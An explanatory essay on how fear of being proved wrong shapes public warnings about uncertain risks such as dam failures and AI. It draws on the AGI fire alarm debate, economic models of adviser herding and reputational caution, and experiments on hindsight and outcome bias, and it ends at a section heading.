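# How the fear of being proved wrong shapes what officials and company leaders say about AI and other uncertain risks

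## Why being judged afterwards matters to people who speak about future risks

Officials and company leaders often have to speak in public about dangers that may never happen, such as floods, epidemics, financial crashes or harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They speak before anyone knows the outcome, and the public judges them afterwards. Speakers who expect this judgement have a reputational incentive, which is the gain or loss in standing they expect from a statement, separate from its truth or usefulness. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied how this incentive affects what people are willing to say. AI is a hard case because the worst outcomes in dispute have never happened, so warnings about them can't be checked against past instances.

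An official responsible for a valley with an old dam might hear from her engineers that the dam has a 5% chance of failing in the spring floods. She can warn the town below, which means lost trade and probably an evacuation, or tell people that the dam is safe enough. The dam then either holds or fails, so there are four possible outcomes for her.

| | The dam fails (5%) | The dam holds (95%) |
|---|---|---|
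| She warned | She was right. She gains standing, unless people ask why she did not do more. | False alarm. She looks alarmist, and people blame her for the cost. |
| She reassured | Miss. She faces blame, an inquiry and perhaps the loss of her post. | She looks calm and sensible, or nobody remembers that she spoke. |

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen, as when a town evacuates and the dam holds. A miss is silence or reassurance before an event that does happen, as when an official calls the dam safe in March and it fails in April.

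If she warns, she will look wrong nineteen times in twenty, even if the engineers' figure is exactly right and warning was the best decision open to her. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example. If a loss is a hundred times worse than the cost of guarding against it, then up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting to avert it once. More generally, a warning is worth giving when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of the event, *L* is the loss that a warning would avert and *C* is the cost of the precautions. At a probability of 5%, a warning is worth giving if the flood would do more than twenty times the harm of the evacuation. Because warnings mostly concern very bad events, they are worth giving even at low probabilities, when the event usually does not happen.

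The calculation for her own standing is different. If the blame is *F* for a false alarm and *M* for a miss, and we ignore any credit for being right, her expected blame is 0.95*F* if she warns and 0.05*M* if she reassures. An official who cares only about her standing therefore warns when *M* is more than nineteen times *F*. The size of the flood matters only if it affects the blame. If she expects a miss to bring ten times as much blame as a false alarm, she reassures, even if the flood would do a thousand times the harm of the evacuation. Blame can also lead officials to warn too readily. An official who expects a miss to end her career and a false alarm to bring a week of ridicule might put *M* at a thousand times *F*. She would then warn of a 0.5% risk even if the flood would do only fifty times the harm of the evacuation and the public would do better to stay at home. The table thus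 implies that blame can push officials either way, and that they say the right thing only when blame is in roughly the same proportion as harm.

Which of the two errors speakers fear more is an empirical question. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect to look alarmist and wasteful if nothing happens.

Holding back can also be good judgement. A reader who replied to *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* pointed out that the shepherd and his neighbours may have different stakes. Suppose a wolf would do the shepherd a hundred times as much harm as giving a warning, but would do the neighbours only ten times as much harm as turning out. The twentieth false alarm may still be worthwhile for him, but by then it is no longer worthwhile for them to come, so nobody answers the twenty-first, which might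 be real. An official who holds back to save her credibility for a larger danger looks, from outside, the same as one who is protecting her career.

The example so far assumes that the warning has no effect on the dam. Suppose instead that the official lowers the reservoir and the dam holds because of it. Her warning will then look like a false alarm. The tendency for successful warnings to look mistaken afterwards is called the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists use the term for something else. Another reader of the same essay observed that when people respond properly and the disaster doesn't happen, the less informed conclude that the warner cried wolf. If precautions always worked, the top left-hand cell of the table would be empty and every warning would fall in the top right-hand cell, so a more competent official would seem to have raised more false alarms.

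She can avoid the outcomes in the table by hedging, which means wording a statement so that little could show it to be wrong, for instance "residents should remain aware that conditions at the dam may change". Readers of the essay disagreed about how well this works. One thought that the easiest way to stay believable is to give no timetable. Another replied that people who say only that a wolf will come eventually get little credit when one does, and that the attention goes to those who made an unlikely prediction and were right. If the second reader is right, concern for reputation pushes speakers with a position to lose into vagueness, and those trying to make a name for themselves into bold claims.

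Two well-studied biases make it harder for the public to remember that an official gave a 5% risk and to judge the official by that number. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. After a dam breaks, residents say that anyone could have seen the cracks, and failing to predict the break looks like negligence. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decider knew at the time. If the dam holds, a reasonable evacuation looks like panic, and the town council calls it a blunder. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* recommends that people respond to a warning that came to nothing by asking what probability the danger deserves and whether that is high enough to call for precautions. Hardly anyone can do this from a single event, since one dry spring is about as compatible with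 a 5% risk as with a 1% risk. It takes a long record of forecasts, which most officials don't leave.

### The fire alarm argument

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, applied a version of this worry to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of what human minds do. Many people at the time thought AGI was too distant to prepare for and that work could begin once it came nearer. Yudkowsky answered that they would never get a sign that it was time to begin.

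His argument starts from real fire alarms. Most of them ring when there is no fire, and he thought an alarm was weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who sit still when they see smoke will leave when the alarm rings. He concluded that an alarm mainly works by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. Without an alarm, people facing an ambiguous danger hesitate and take this for doubt about the danger. He thought they were mostly worried about looking foolish.

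He went on to say that people will be able to dispute every sign of AGI until AGI itself arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. If the people closest to an invention cannot see it coming, no milestone will persuade everyone else at once. People who wait for concern to become respectable will therefore speak up too late to be of much use.

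The psychology comes from an experiment that Latane and Darley (1968) reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. People filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with others. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, gives the results. Of the people who were alone, 75% went out to report the smoke. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups (three out of eight). When one participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of these participants reported it.

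If people in groups of three had acted as they do alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance.

It is much less clear why the groups sat still, and the fire alarm argument depends on the reason. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person puts on a calm face and takes the others' calm faces as a sign of safety. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, calls this the "fear shame hypothesis" in a long reply to him. She notes that Latane and Darley themselves leaned towards another account, in which people simply don't see a stimulus as dangerous when those around them are relaxed. The participants who stayed apparently said that they had not recognized the smoke as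 smoke. *Bystander Apathy* adds diffusion of responsibility, where each person hopes that someone else will take the trouble to act first. Only the first explanation involves fear for one's reputation. In the second, the presence of others has changed what people believe, and they are sincere when they say that nothing is wrong.

Applying that experiment to AI policy requires several further assumptions. The students risked an awkward glance within the next minute, whereas an official may be judged years later, when the outcome has proved her right or wrong. Reluctance to look frightened is related to fear of being proved wrong, but an official can have one without the other. If she expects a flood tomorrow, she may be happy to look frightened today. The students also had no duty to watch for fires, whereas an official often has a duty to watch for risks, and someone will ask her about it.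 Finally, the smoke was harmless, so the students who stayed seated were right that there was no fire. The experiment cannot help settle the dispute over whether the danger from AI is real.

Laboratory results may not apply even to other emergencies. Skeptoid, a podcast, quotes a later cross-national study of video recordings, which found that in real public fights "intervention is the norm" and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. Both findings may be right, because a fight is less ambiguous than a wisp of smoke. If so, group paralysis is specific to unclear dangers, and the analogy to AI would still hold.

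Grace accepts for the sake of argument that shame makes people less cautious, but she rejects the idea that they need an alarm to overcome it. People often stay where they are even when a real alarm sounds. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing and the participant surrounded by actors still didn't leave. In her view, people usually escape a shared danger because evidence slowly accumulates, discussion grows, and a few individuals speak early and accept the embarrassment. Social pressure slows this process without stopping it. Where an alarm does help, she suggests, it may be because it provides evidence independent of the listener's own judgement, which a cautious person can use to defend leaving the building. A gauge with a red line would do the same for the official at the dam. By the end of her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, she thinks that something broader than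 shame is at work, though many of the mechanisms she considers would still make people less cautious when others are watching.

Later events offer some support for both Yudkowsky and Grace. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI systems have since passed benchmarks that people once proposed as alarms, but few observers concluded that AGI was imminent. That fits Yudkowsky's prediction that no milestone would produce agreement. The same page records that ChatGPT's release raised public awareness and that attention to AI safety grew considerably afterwards, which is closer to Grace's view that concern builds without any single decisive sign.

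### Three motives for the same words

Yudkowsky supported his argument with a story that shows how hard motives are to read. At a conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve in the next two years. The panel went silent. Eventually two of them hesitantly offered answers, one of which was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes.

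Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence had been a performance, and that his question had made them consider what they really expected for the first time. But the panellists may equally have had sincere views about the long run and no idea about the next two years. They may have been reluctant to make a claim that anyone could check so soon. Some may have needed funding for their laboratories and not wanted to tell a full hall what their field could not do. The story also comes from one side of the argument.

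The motive behind nearly any public statement about risk is hard to identify. Suppose engineers report a 5% chance that a dam will fail, and an official tells the town below it that there is no cause for alarm. She may privately accept the 5% but fear being proved wrong and ridiculed if she evacuates the town for nothing. She may have an interest in the outcome, such as an election in May or a brother who is selling houses below the dam, and would then say the same thing even if nobody ever reviewed her words. Or she may have read the engineers' report and found it unconvincing. Warnings are just as hard to interpret. An official who emphasizes the danger may be trying to avoid blame for missing a disaster or to get a larger budget, and she may also believe what she says. For people who speak about AI, the interest might be votes, sales, investment or research funding.

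In principle, the three motives leave different evidence. If a person fears being wrong, her public statements should differ from her private estimates, and the gap should shrink when she can speak anonymously or when nobody will be able to check. If she has an interest to protect, her statements should change when her stake does, as when she leaves the company or loses the election. If she sincerely believes what she says, neither kind of change should alter it, and her decisions about her own money and family should reflect it. But the smoky room is a reason not to rely too heavily on these tests. If the presence of others can persuade people that smoke is steam, then social pressure can change the belief itself, and a private estimate that matches the public statement does not prove that the pressure was absent. Interests can probably change beliefs in the same way.

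Yudkowsky proposed a test that people can run on themselves. They imagine that their estimate of the danger stays the same, but that everyone else shares it and agrees on what to do. If acting in that situation feels quite different, something other than uncertainty about the danger was holding them back. Outsiders can't use this test because they have only the speaker's words and the context. They therefore need to ask whether a formal model, an experiment, a forecaster's record, a minister's speech or any other evidence on the subject can help them distinguish fear of being wrong from vested interest, and either of them from plain belief.

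## Formal models of advisers who want to look competent

Economists usually study reputational incentives by modeling an adviser who knows something her audience does not, makes a recommendation, and cares what the audience then concludes about her competence. A simpler calculation, which is only an illustration and does not come from the published literature, makes these models easier to follow.

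### A threshold for speaking up

Suppose the official at the dam cares only about her standing. She gains *s* if she warns and the dam fails. She loses *f* for a false alarm, and *b* if she stays silent and the dam fails (*f* and *b* are the *F* and *M* of the earlier example). If she stays silent and the dam holds, nobody notices. Let *p* be the probability that the dam fails if she says nothing, and *h* the probability that the response to her warning prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened.

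If she warns, the dam fails with probability *p*(1 − *h*), so she can expect *p*(1 − *h*)*s* − (1 − *p*(1 − *h*))*f*. If she stays silent, she can expect −*pb*. Warning is better for her only if

*p* > *f* / ((1 − *h*)(*s* + *f*) + *b*)

With *s*, *f* and *b* all equal to 1 and a warning that cannot affect the dam (*h* = 0), the threshold is 1/3, so she keeps a 30% risk of a flood to herself. If the response would prevent half of all failures (*h* = 0.5), the threshold rises to 1/2 because of the prevention paradox: half of the failures she correctly foresees will now look like false alarms. At *h* = 0, the threshold falls to 5% only if *s* + *b* = 19*f*. The earlier ratio of nineteen to one included only blame, but here credit for a correct warning counts towards it too.

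It matters a good deal whether the nineteen consists mostly of blame or mostly of credit.

| What the speaker cares about | Threshold at *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equally (*s* = *f* = *b* = 1) | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| Mostly blame for a miss (*s* = *f* = 1, *b* = 18) | 5% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Mostly credit for a correct warning (*s* = 18, *f* = *b* = 1) | 5% | 9.5% | 34% |

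A speaker who fears an inquiry starts to warn at almost the same level of risk whether or not her warning will work. A speaker who wants to be known for having been right has less reason to warn as warnings become more effective, because an effective warning prevents the event that would have proved her right.

Society's threshold is still *C*/*L*, the cost of precautions divided by the loss they avert. A more effective response averts more loss, so society's threshold falls as *h* rises, while hers goes up. She therefore needs a higher probability before she speaks in the cases where a warning would help most. In the top row of the table, where *h* = 0.9, she says nothing about an 80% risk that a cheap repair would very probably remove.

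### Agreeing with the audience and with colleagues

The calculation takes *s*, *f* and *b* as given, while the published models derive them from what a reasonable audience would infer about the speaker. The best-known model is Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), which Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) restated in symbols in a comment with the same title. Both papers are about managers deciding whether to invest, but "the investment will pay" can be replaced with "the dam will fail".

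Each adviser is either able or not, and neither she nor the audience knows which. An able adviser's private evidence tends to point to the right outcome, while other advisers' evidence is no better than a coin toss. Let *a* be the probability that an adviser's evidence is right, averaged over the two possibilities. The audience hears her report, sees the outcome and revises its opinion of her. In the symmetric version of the model, the standing she gains by being right or loses by being wrong doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so she reports the one she thinks more likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that her report follows her evidence only if the probability everyone assigned to the event beforehand lies between 1 − *a* and *a*.

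Rare disasters hardly ever meet this condition. If everyone starts from a 5% chance that the dam will fail, her evidence has to be at least 95% accurate. Suppose it is 80% accurate and points to a failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure rises from 5% to about 17%, and society would want to know this if the loss were more than about six times the cost of precautions. But "the dam is safe" will still be right about 83% of the time, so that is what she says. An accuracy of 95% is also hard to reach, because the average includes the coin-tossers. Even if able advisers never made a mistake, the audience would have to be 90% sure that she was one of them for the average to reach 95%.

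Her threshold rises from 1/3 in the illustration to 1/2 in this model because a correct reassurance, which earned her nothing in the illustration, now earns her as much as a correct warning.

Scharfstein and Stein studied what happens when a second adviser speaks after the first. They found that managers may copy each other and ignore what they privately know, which is rational for their careers but wasteful for everyone else. This is herding, or moving a forecast towards what others say to avoid being wrong alone. *Learning from Experts*, Valsecchi's (2018) survey of this literature, explains the mechanism. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, able managers all see the same evidence, while the others see noise. If two managers disagree, at least one of them must lack ability. If they agree and are both wrong, they may both be able but unlucky, so they share the blame.

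Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding can arise even when the advisers' evidence is independent. In an example with invented numbers, everyone starts from a 40% chance of a flood, and each adviser's evidence is 70% accurate. The first adviser's evidence suggests safety, and she says so. The second adviser's evidence suggests danger, which cancels out the first and returns his estimate to 40%. Since a flood is still less likely than not, he also reports safety. A listener who took both reports at face value would put the risk at about 11%, although the advisers' actual evidence leaves it at 40%.

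Advisers may also copy each other without concern for their reputations. In what economists call statistical herding, people who care only about making the right decision treat others' earlier choices as evidence and reasonably let that evidence outweigh their own. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that statistical and reputational herding lead to exactly the same decisions in the simplest case, where the evidence is independent and two-valued and the stakes are equal on both sides. So if five officials in a row give the same reassurance, we cannot tell from their agreement whether they are protecting themselves or have persuaded one another.

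A later model, by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), allows for evidence that varies in strength. In Valsecchi's account, the adviser cares only about being thought a good forecaster. If the audience expects her to report her evidence exactly, she does better by reporting something else, usually closer to what the audience already believes. The audience anticipates this and discounts what she says. At best she can send one of two messages, which convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength. When the audience is sure enough of its view beforehand, she cannot convey even the direction. The audience is not fooled, but the lost information is a serious problem for decisions about precautions, because a council that hears only "riskier than usual" cannot tell a 2% risk from a 20% one.

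Adding advisers does not necessarily help. When forecasters care about their standing relative to one another and their evidence is independent, each behaves as they would alone. In Visser and Swank's model of committees, which Valsecchi also summarizes, members who worry about their reputations settle their differences in private and then agree in public. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this public agreement from real agreement.

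### Newcomers and established advisers

Concern for reputation can make advisers exaggerate as well as make them timid. Prendergast and Stole showed in 1996 how one person might do both at different stages of a career. In their model, a manager knows how able she is and decides each year how much to invest in a project. An able manager has more precise evidence, so she has good reason to move further from the starting consensus. Newcomers who want to look able therefore overreact to what they learn. Later in her career, changing course would reveal that a manager's earlier judgements were poor, so she sticks to her position even when new evidence counts against it. By the same reasoning, an analyst who made her name by predicting a disaster might be slow to withdraw the prediction.

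Contests produce exaggeration more directly. Valsecchi describes a model with very many forecasters in which the closest forecast wins a prize, which is shared if there are several winners. An honest forecast is the most likely to be right, but it is also likely to be close to everyone else's. Forecasters therefore give their private evidence more weight than an honest forecast would, so that they stand out if they are right. The rigidity in Prendergast and Stole's model does not always occur. In a model by Li, advisers report twice before the outcome is known, and changing their minds can signal ability, provided that able advisers' evidence improves faster than other advisers'.

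Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, modelled the caution of established advisers. Their adviser recommends either a safe option or a risky one, such as a standard treatment or a new procedure. If her client takes the risky option, everyone sees whether it works, and her standing rises by *g* or falls by *d*. If the client takes the safe option, nobody learns anything about her. She may also receive a bonus *k* for a success. She recommends the risky option when she thinks its chance of success is above

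*d* / (*g* + *k* + *d*)

This is the dam official's threshold with *h* and *b* set to zero. If a success raises her standing by 10 points and a failure lowers it by 30, she has to be 75% sure. A bonus worth 20 points lowers the threshold to 50%. The probability that the client follows her advice cancels out, so being listened to more does not by itself make her more careful.

For the cutoff to rise with an adviser's standing, the damage from failure must grow with her standing by enough to outweigh any growth in the benefit of success. At the cutoff, the growth in *d*, multiplied by the chance of failure, must be at least as large as the growth in *g*, multiplied by the chance of success. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that this holds. They try to derive it in an appendix for normally distributed evidence, but the algebra contains an error. It implies that advisers who were better regarded before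 a failure have lower standing after it, whereas Bayes' rule implies the opposite. The appendix also includes a case in which the condition fails and well-regarded advisers take more risks than others.

A small example shows why the assumption is still plausible. Suppose that risky recommendations succeed 80% of the time when able advisers make them and 50% of the time when others do. The audience gives a newcomer a 20% chance of being able. By Bayes' rule, a success raises this to 29% and a failure lowers it to 9%, so she breaks even on a recommendation with a 56% chance of success. For an established adviser who starts at 80%, a success raises the figure only to 86%, while a failure lowers it to 62%. Because she gains less from a success and loses more from a failure than the newcomer does, she needs a 74% chance of success to break even.

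In both cases, the break-even point equals the success rate that the audience expects from the adviser. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) analysed the problem this creates in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*. The weakest risky recommendation an adviser will make has a lower chance of success than her average one, but the audience judges her by the average. She should therefore expect to lose standing whenever she makes a borderline recommendation. The adviser in their model shares the organization's aims and is neither biased nor especially afraid of risk. If a success helps the organization as much as a failure harms it, the organization wants every project with more than a 50% chance of success, but she requires a higher chance before she will recommend one.

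The bias is small in Lukyanov and colleagues' numerical example, where the adviser's cutoff is about 52.5%, but they chose the numbers only as an illustration. The direction of the bias also depends on the assumption that she does not know her own ability. They cite Chen's 2015 finding that advisers who do know their ability may recommend too many risky projects.

Applying these results to warnings requires putting blame for a miss back into the formula. Everyone can see whether the dam fails, even if the official says nothing, so silence does not protect her the way safe advice protects the adviser in these models. Including this blame can reverse the conclusion. If a miss damages the speaker's standing as much as a false alarm does, the newcomer in the example warns when the chance of failure is above 36%, and the established official when it is above 43%. If a miss destroys the speaker's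 standing completely, the thresholds are 28% for the newcomer and 18% for the established official, because she has more standing to lose. Whether eminent people are more reluctant to warn thus depends on how severely the public punishes silence, which theory alone cannot settle.

An adviser can sometimes avoid a visible result by warning of danger instead of staying silent. Suppose an inspector has to sign a certificate before anyone may live below a dam. If she refuses, nobody moves in and nobody finds out whether she was wrong about the danger. The incentive to avoid being proved wrong would then make her too quick to see danger.

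### Advice that nobody can test

An adviser who has to say something can still choose how testable to make it. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who can tell people either to take an action or to take it only under a stated condition. For example, an official could say "leave" or "leave if the water passes the red line". A competent expert's conditional advice is more useful because he will have chosen a condition that predicts whether the action is right. Conditional advice also lets people find out whether he is competent, while simple advice reveals nothing about him whatever happens.

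In one of Davies's examples, people start with a 25% belief that the expert is competent, and conditional advice would raise the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 60%. The belief rises to 37.5% if the advice proves right and falls to about 6% if it proves wrong. These changes average out to zero, so an expert who valued each point of reputation equally would always give the conditional advice. An expert leaves out the condition only if losing reputation hurts him more than gaining the same amount pleases him, and if his reputation matters enough to him to outweigh the benefit of being accurate. With the payoffs Davies chose, the largest possible gain in reputation had to be worth about three times as much to the expert as a correct decision.

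This precisely describes one form of hedging, which depends on the audience's ignorance. People cannot blame the expert for leaving out a condition they have never heard of. Davies had the early months of COVID-19 in mind and notes that this became less true as the public learned more. Once the residents know that a gauge exists, they can blame an official who never mentions it.

### When the audience must choose between two speakers

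Most of these models assume that an adviser's reward depends directly on how competent the audience believes she is. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (draft dated November 2026), Hörner and Onuchic instead assume that the audience picks one of two speakers, each of whom wants to be picked, and they reach a more hopeful result. One speaker knows the truth and the other, whom they call the quack, knows nothing. They apply the model mainly to AI chatbots whose answers human raters compare in pairs, and also to rival news outlets.

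For example, two engineers might each tell a mayor how high the river will rise, between a known minimum and maximum. One has the gauge readings and the other is guessing. The mayor has her own rough estimate, which may be off by up to a third of that range. If only one engineer's figure is compatible with her estimate, she picks him. If both are compatible, she has no reason to prefer either. If she then tossed a coin, the guesser would name a figure in the middle, since that is compatible with most of the estimates she might hold, and advisers would again be drawn towards what their audience already believes.

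Suppose instead that the mayor leans towards the figure further from the middle. In this model, such a figure is "extreme" only in the sense that it was less likely beforehand to look plausible. If she leans by the right amount, she exactly cancels the advantage of moderation. The guesser then does equally well with any figure, and the informed engineer does best by telling the truth. With an error of this size, the most extreme figure possible wins 78% of the contests in which both figures look plausible, and the mayor picks the informed engineer 74% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other equilibrium, form of debate or rule announced in advance would let her pick him more often.

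The guesser gives moderate figures again when the contest is uneven. If the mayor thinks one engineer is three times as likely as the other to be informed, and that engineer is in fact guessing, he names a figure in the middle third of the range. Guessers may also avoid extreme figures when extreme outcomes are rare, as they usually are with disasters. The informed speaker tells the truth in all these cases.

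This result offers only limited reassurance to an official deciding whether to issue a warning. The mayor chooses before the river rises, so nobody judges the engineers with hindsight. The model also has other equilibria, including one in which the engineers' statements carry no information and the mayor picks at random. Still, it shows that concern for reputation need not pull speakers towards the consensus. An audience can remove that pull by giving some extra credit to surprising claims that pass its own checks.

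### The case for penalizing false alarms

Removing the penalty for false alarms altogether would encourage people to speak up, but it would also encourage careless warnings. In the threshold formula, setting *f* to zero lowers the threshold to zero, so the speaker warns of every risk, however slight, as long as she expects any credit for a correct warning or any blame for a miss. She has no reason to check her evidence first, because the harm from a false alarm falls on the people who close their shops and leave their homes, not on her.

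They also lose the benefit of later warnings, because they learn to ignore them as the shepherd's neighbours did. A reader of *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* compared such warnings to oversensitive car alarms, which everyone ignores. Suppose an official issues a hundred warnings of 1% risks and five warnings of 30% risks, all in the same words. On average, about 2.4% of the warnings will come true. Residents who would leave only if the risk were at least 5% will reasonably ignore all of them, including the five they would most want to act on. A penalty that discouraged the hundred warnings of 1% risks would make the other five believable.

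The formula also indicates how large the penalty should be. At *h* = 0, the speaker's threshold equals society's when

*f* = (*s* + *b*) × *C* / (*L* − *C*)

The result is always above zero, so the defenders of penalties are right that false alarms should be penalized. But it is small for the dangers people usually have in mind when they talk about warnings. If the loss is twenty times the cost of precautions and *s* and *b* are both 1, the right penalty for a false alarm is about 0.11, or roughly a ninth of the penalty for a miss. If the response has an even chance of preventing the disaster and the other numbers stay the same, the penalty falls to about 0.08. When precautions cost half as much as the loss they avert, it rises to 2, or twice the penalty for a miss. A public that treats all mistaken warnings alike will therefore be too harsh on people who warn of catastrophes and too lenient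 on those who demand expensive precautions against modest harms.

A single penalty also treats a careful warning of a 5% risk the same as a confident prediction of doom. If speakers give probabilities, the penalty can depend on how confident they were. For example, it can be the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. When no flood comes, the outcome counts as 0, so the penalty is 0.0025 for someone who said 5% and 0.81 for someone who said 90%. This rule barely penalizes honest warnings of small risks and still heavily penalizes alarmism, but it does nothing about speakers who refuse to give a number.

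Lukyanov and colleagues find that an organization that wants franker advice can get it for less by protecting advisers after a failure than by rewarding them for success (39% less in their numerical example). A success bonus goes mostly to confident advisers, who would have made the same recommendation without it, while protection after failure goes disproportionately to the borderline cases that the organization is trying to encourage. They also find that removing all the excess caution is never worth the expense, because the last few recommendations gained barely break even.

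Besides money, the protection can be a guarantee that the adviser keeps her post, or a rule that reviewers record whether her decision was defensible when she made it. Under such a rule, reviewers could spare an official who evacuated a town on a sound estimate that the dam had a 5% chance of failing, and still penalize one who had never read the engineers' report. The rule would work only if reviewers could set aside their knowledge of whether the dam later failed.

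## Experiments on how people judge a forecast once the outcome is known

In experiments, people often fail to set aside an outcome they already know, even when asked to. Psychologists have studied the problem since 1975, when Baruch Fischhoff published his experiments on hindsight bias, and they still disagree about how large the effect is.

### Probabilities that rise after the event

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes a main experiment with about 370 students at two Israeli universities. The students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities to four possible outcomes. One of the five groups read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence stating how the event had ended, and for three of them the stated ending was false.

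Students who did not know how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who wrongly believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The proportional increase tended to be largest for unlikely outcomes. The least expected outcome, a possible ending to a psychotherapy case, went from 6% to 12%.

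A doubling like that could decide how the public judges the official at the dam. Suppose a flood would do fifteen times the harm of an evacuation, so a warning is worth giving if the risk is above about 7%. The engineers put the risk at 5%, and she kept quiet. If residents think after the flood that the risk had been 10%, her defensible silence will look like a blunder. Fischhoff's students who had read an ending overestimated how predictable it was, but only about 2% of them said it had been certain.

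He then tested whether people could ignore the ending if they tried. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing it, and a class of 94 to guess the answers of other students who had not known it. Knowing the ending still raised the probabilities they gave it, by 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second. The second task is close to the work of an inquiry, whose members have to reconstruct what an official could have known. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, an engineer's old memo about a crack would presumably seem more important after a flood.

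Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.60. *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of the people who did not. The same team repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports a *d* of 0.40.

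The two other attempts failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was only 0.12. The reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is lopsided around that figure and may contain a misprint. FORRT's description of the other failed attempt, by Pinto (2024), is so similar that the two may share a sample.

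Failures like these are common in the field. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of 28 original studies (57%) replicated, whereas traders in a prediction market had expected 70% to. The Brazilian result is a good reason to distrust the 10.8-point figure as a general measure, but a weaker reason to doubt that people show hindsight bias about a burst dam. Few readers feel any need to explain a forgotten war in Nepal, while people whose town has just flooded want to know why it happened.

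### Blame for bad luck

Residents could remember the 5% correctly and still condemn the official because the dam broke. To isolate this outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told people the odds the decision-maker had faced, so that they could learn nothing more about the risk from the outcome (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988).

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those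 seven had also given higher ratings after successes.

They found the same pattern where luck was even more obvious. Forty people judged the decision of a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300 on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice to gamble scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. People also considered what would have happened if he had chosen differently. Taking the safe $200 scored 15 if the gamble would have lost and 9 if it would have won. Across all the gambles, these missed outcomes moved the ratings about half as much as real ones. An official who lowers a reservoir in time cannot count on even this smaller effect, because she can't show residents the flood she prevented.

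Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one ending, as people usually do in life, and so could not keep their ratings consistent across two versions. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a *d* of 1.10. When the patient had made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a *d* of 0.77. A death therefore lowered the rating more when the doctor had decided, and an official who decides for a town is, like the doctor, deciding for other people. Even after a death, the doctor's decision scored slightly above zero, so the average participant rated it lower but did not call it wrong.

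Only 44 participants in this replication said they should not consider the outcome, and they too gave lower ratings after a death (*d* = 0.64). Most of the others thought it should count. Perhaps the public sees nothing wrong with judging by results, although some people may have thought the question was about the possible outcomes the doctor should have considered. Neither team included a version that left out the outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap in ratings is blame for failure and how much is credit for success. That distinction matters for the dam official, because her willingness to give an effective warning depends on whether she is trying to avoid blame or earn credit.

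### A flood precaution before and after the flood

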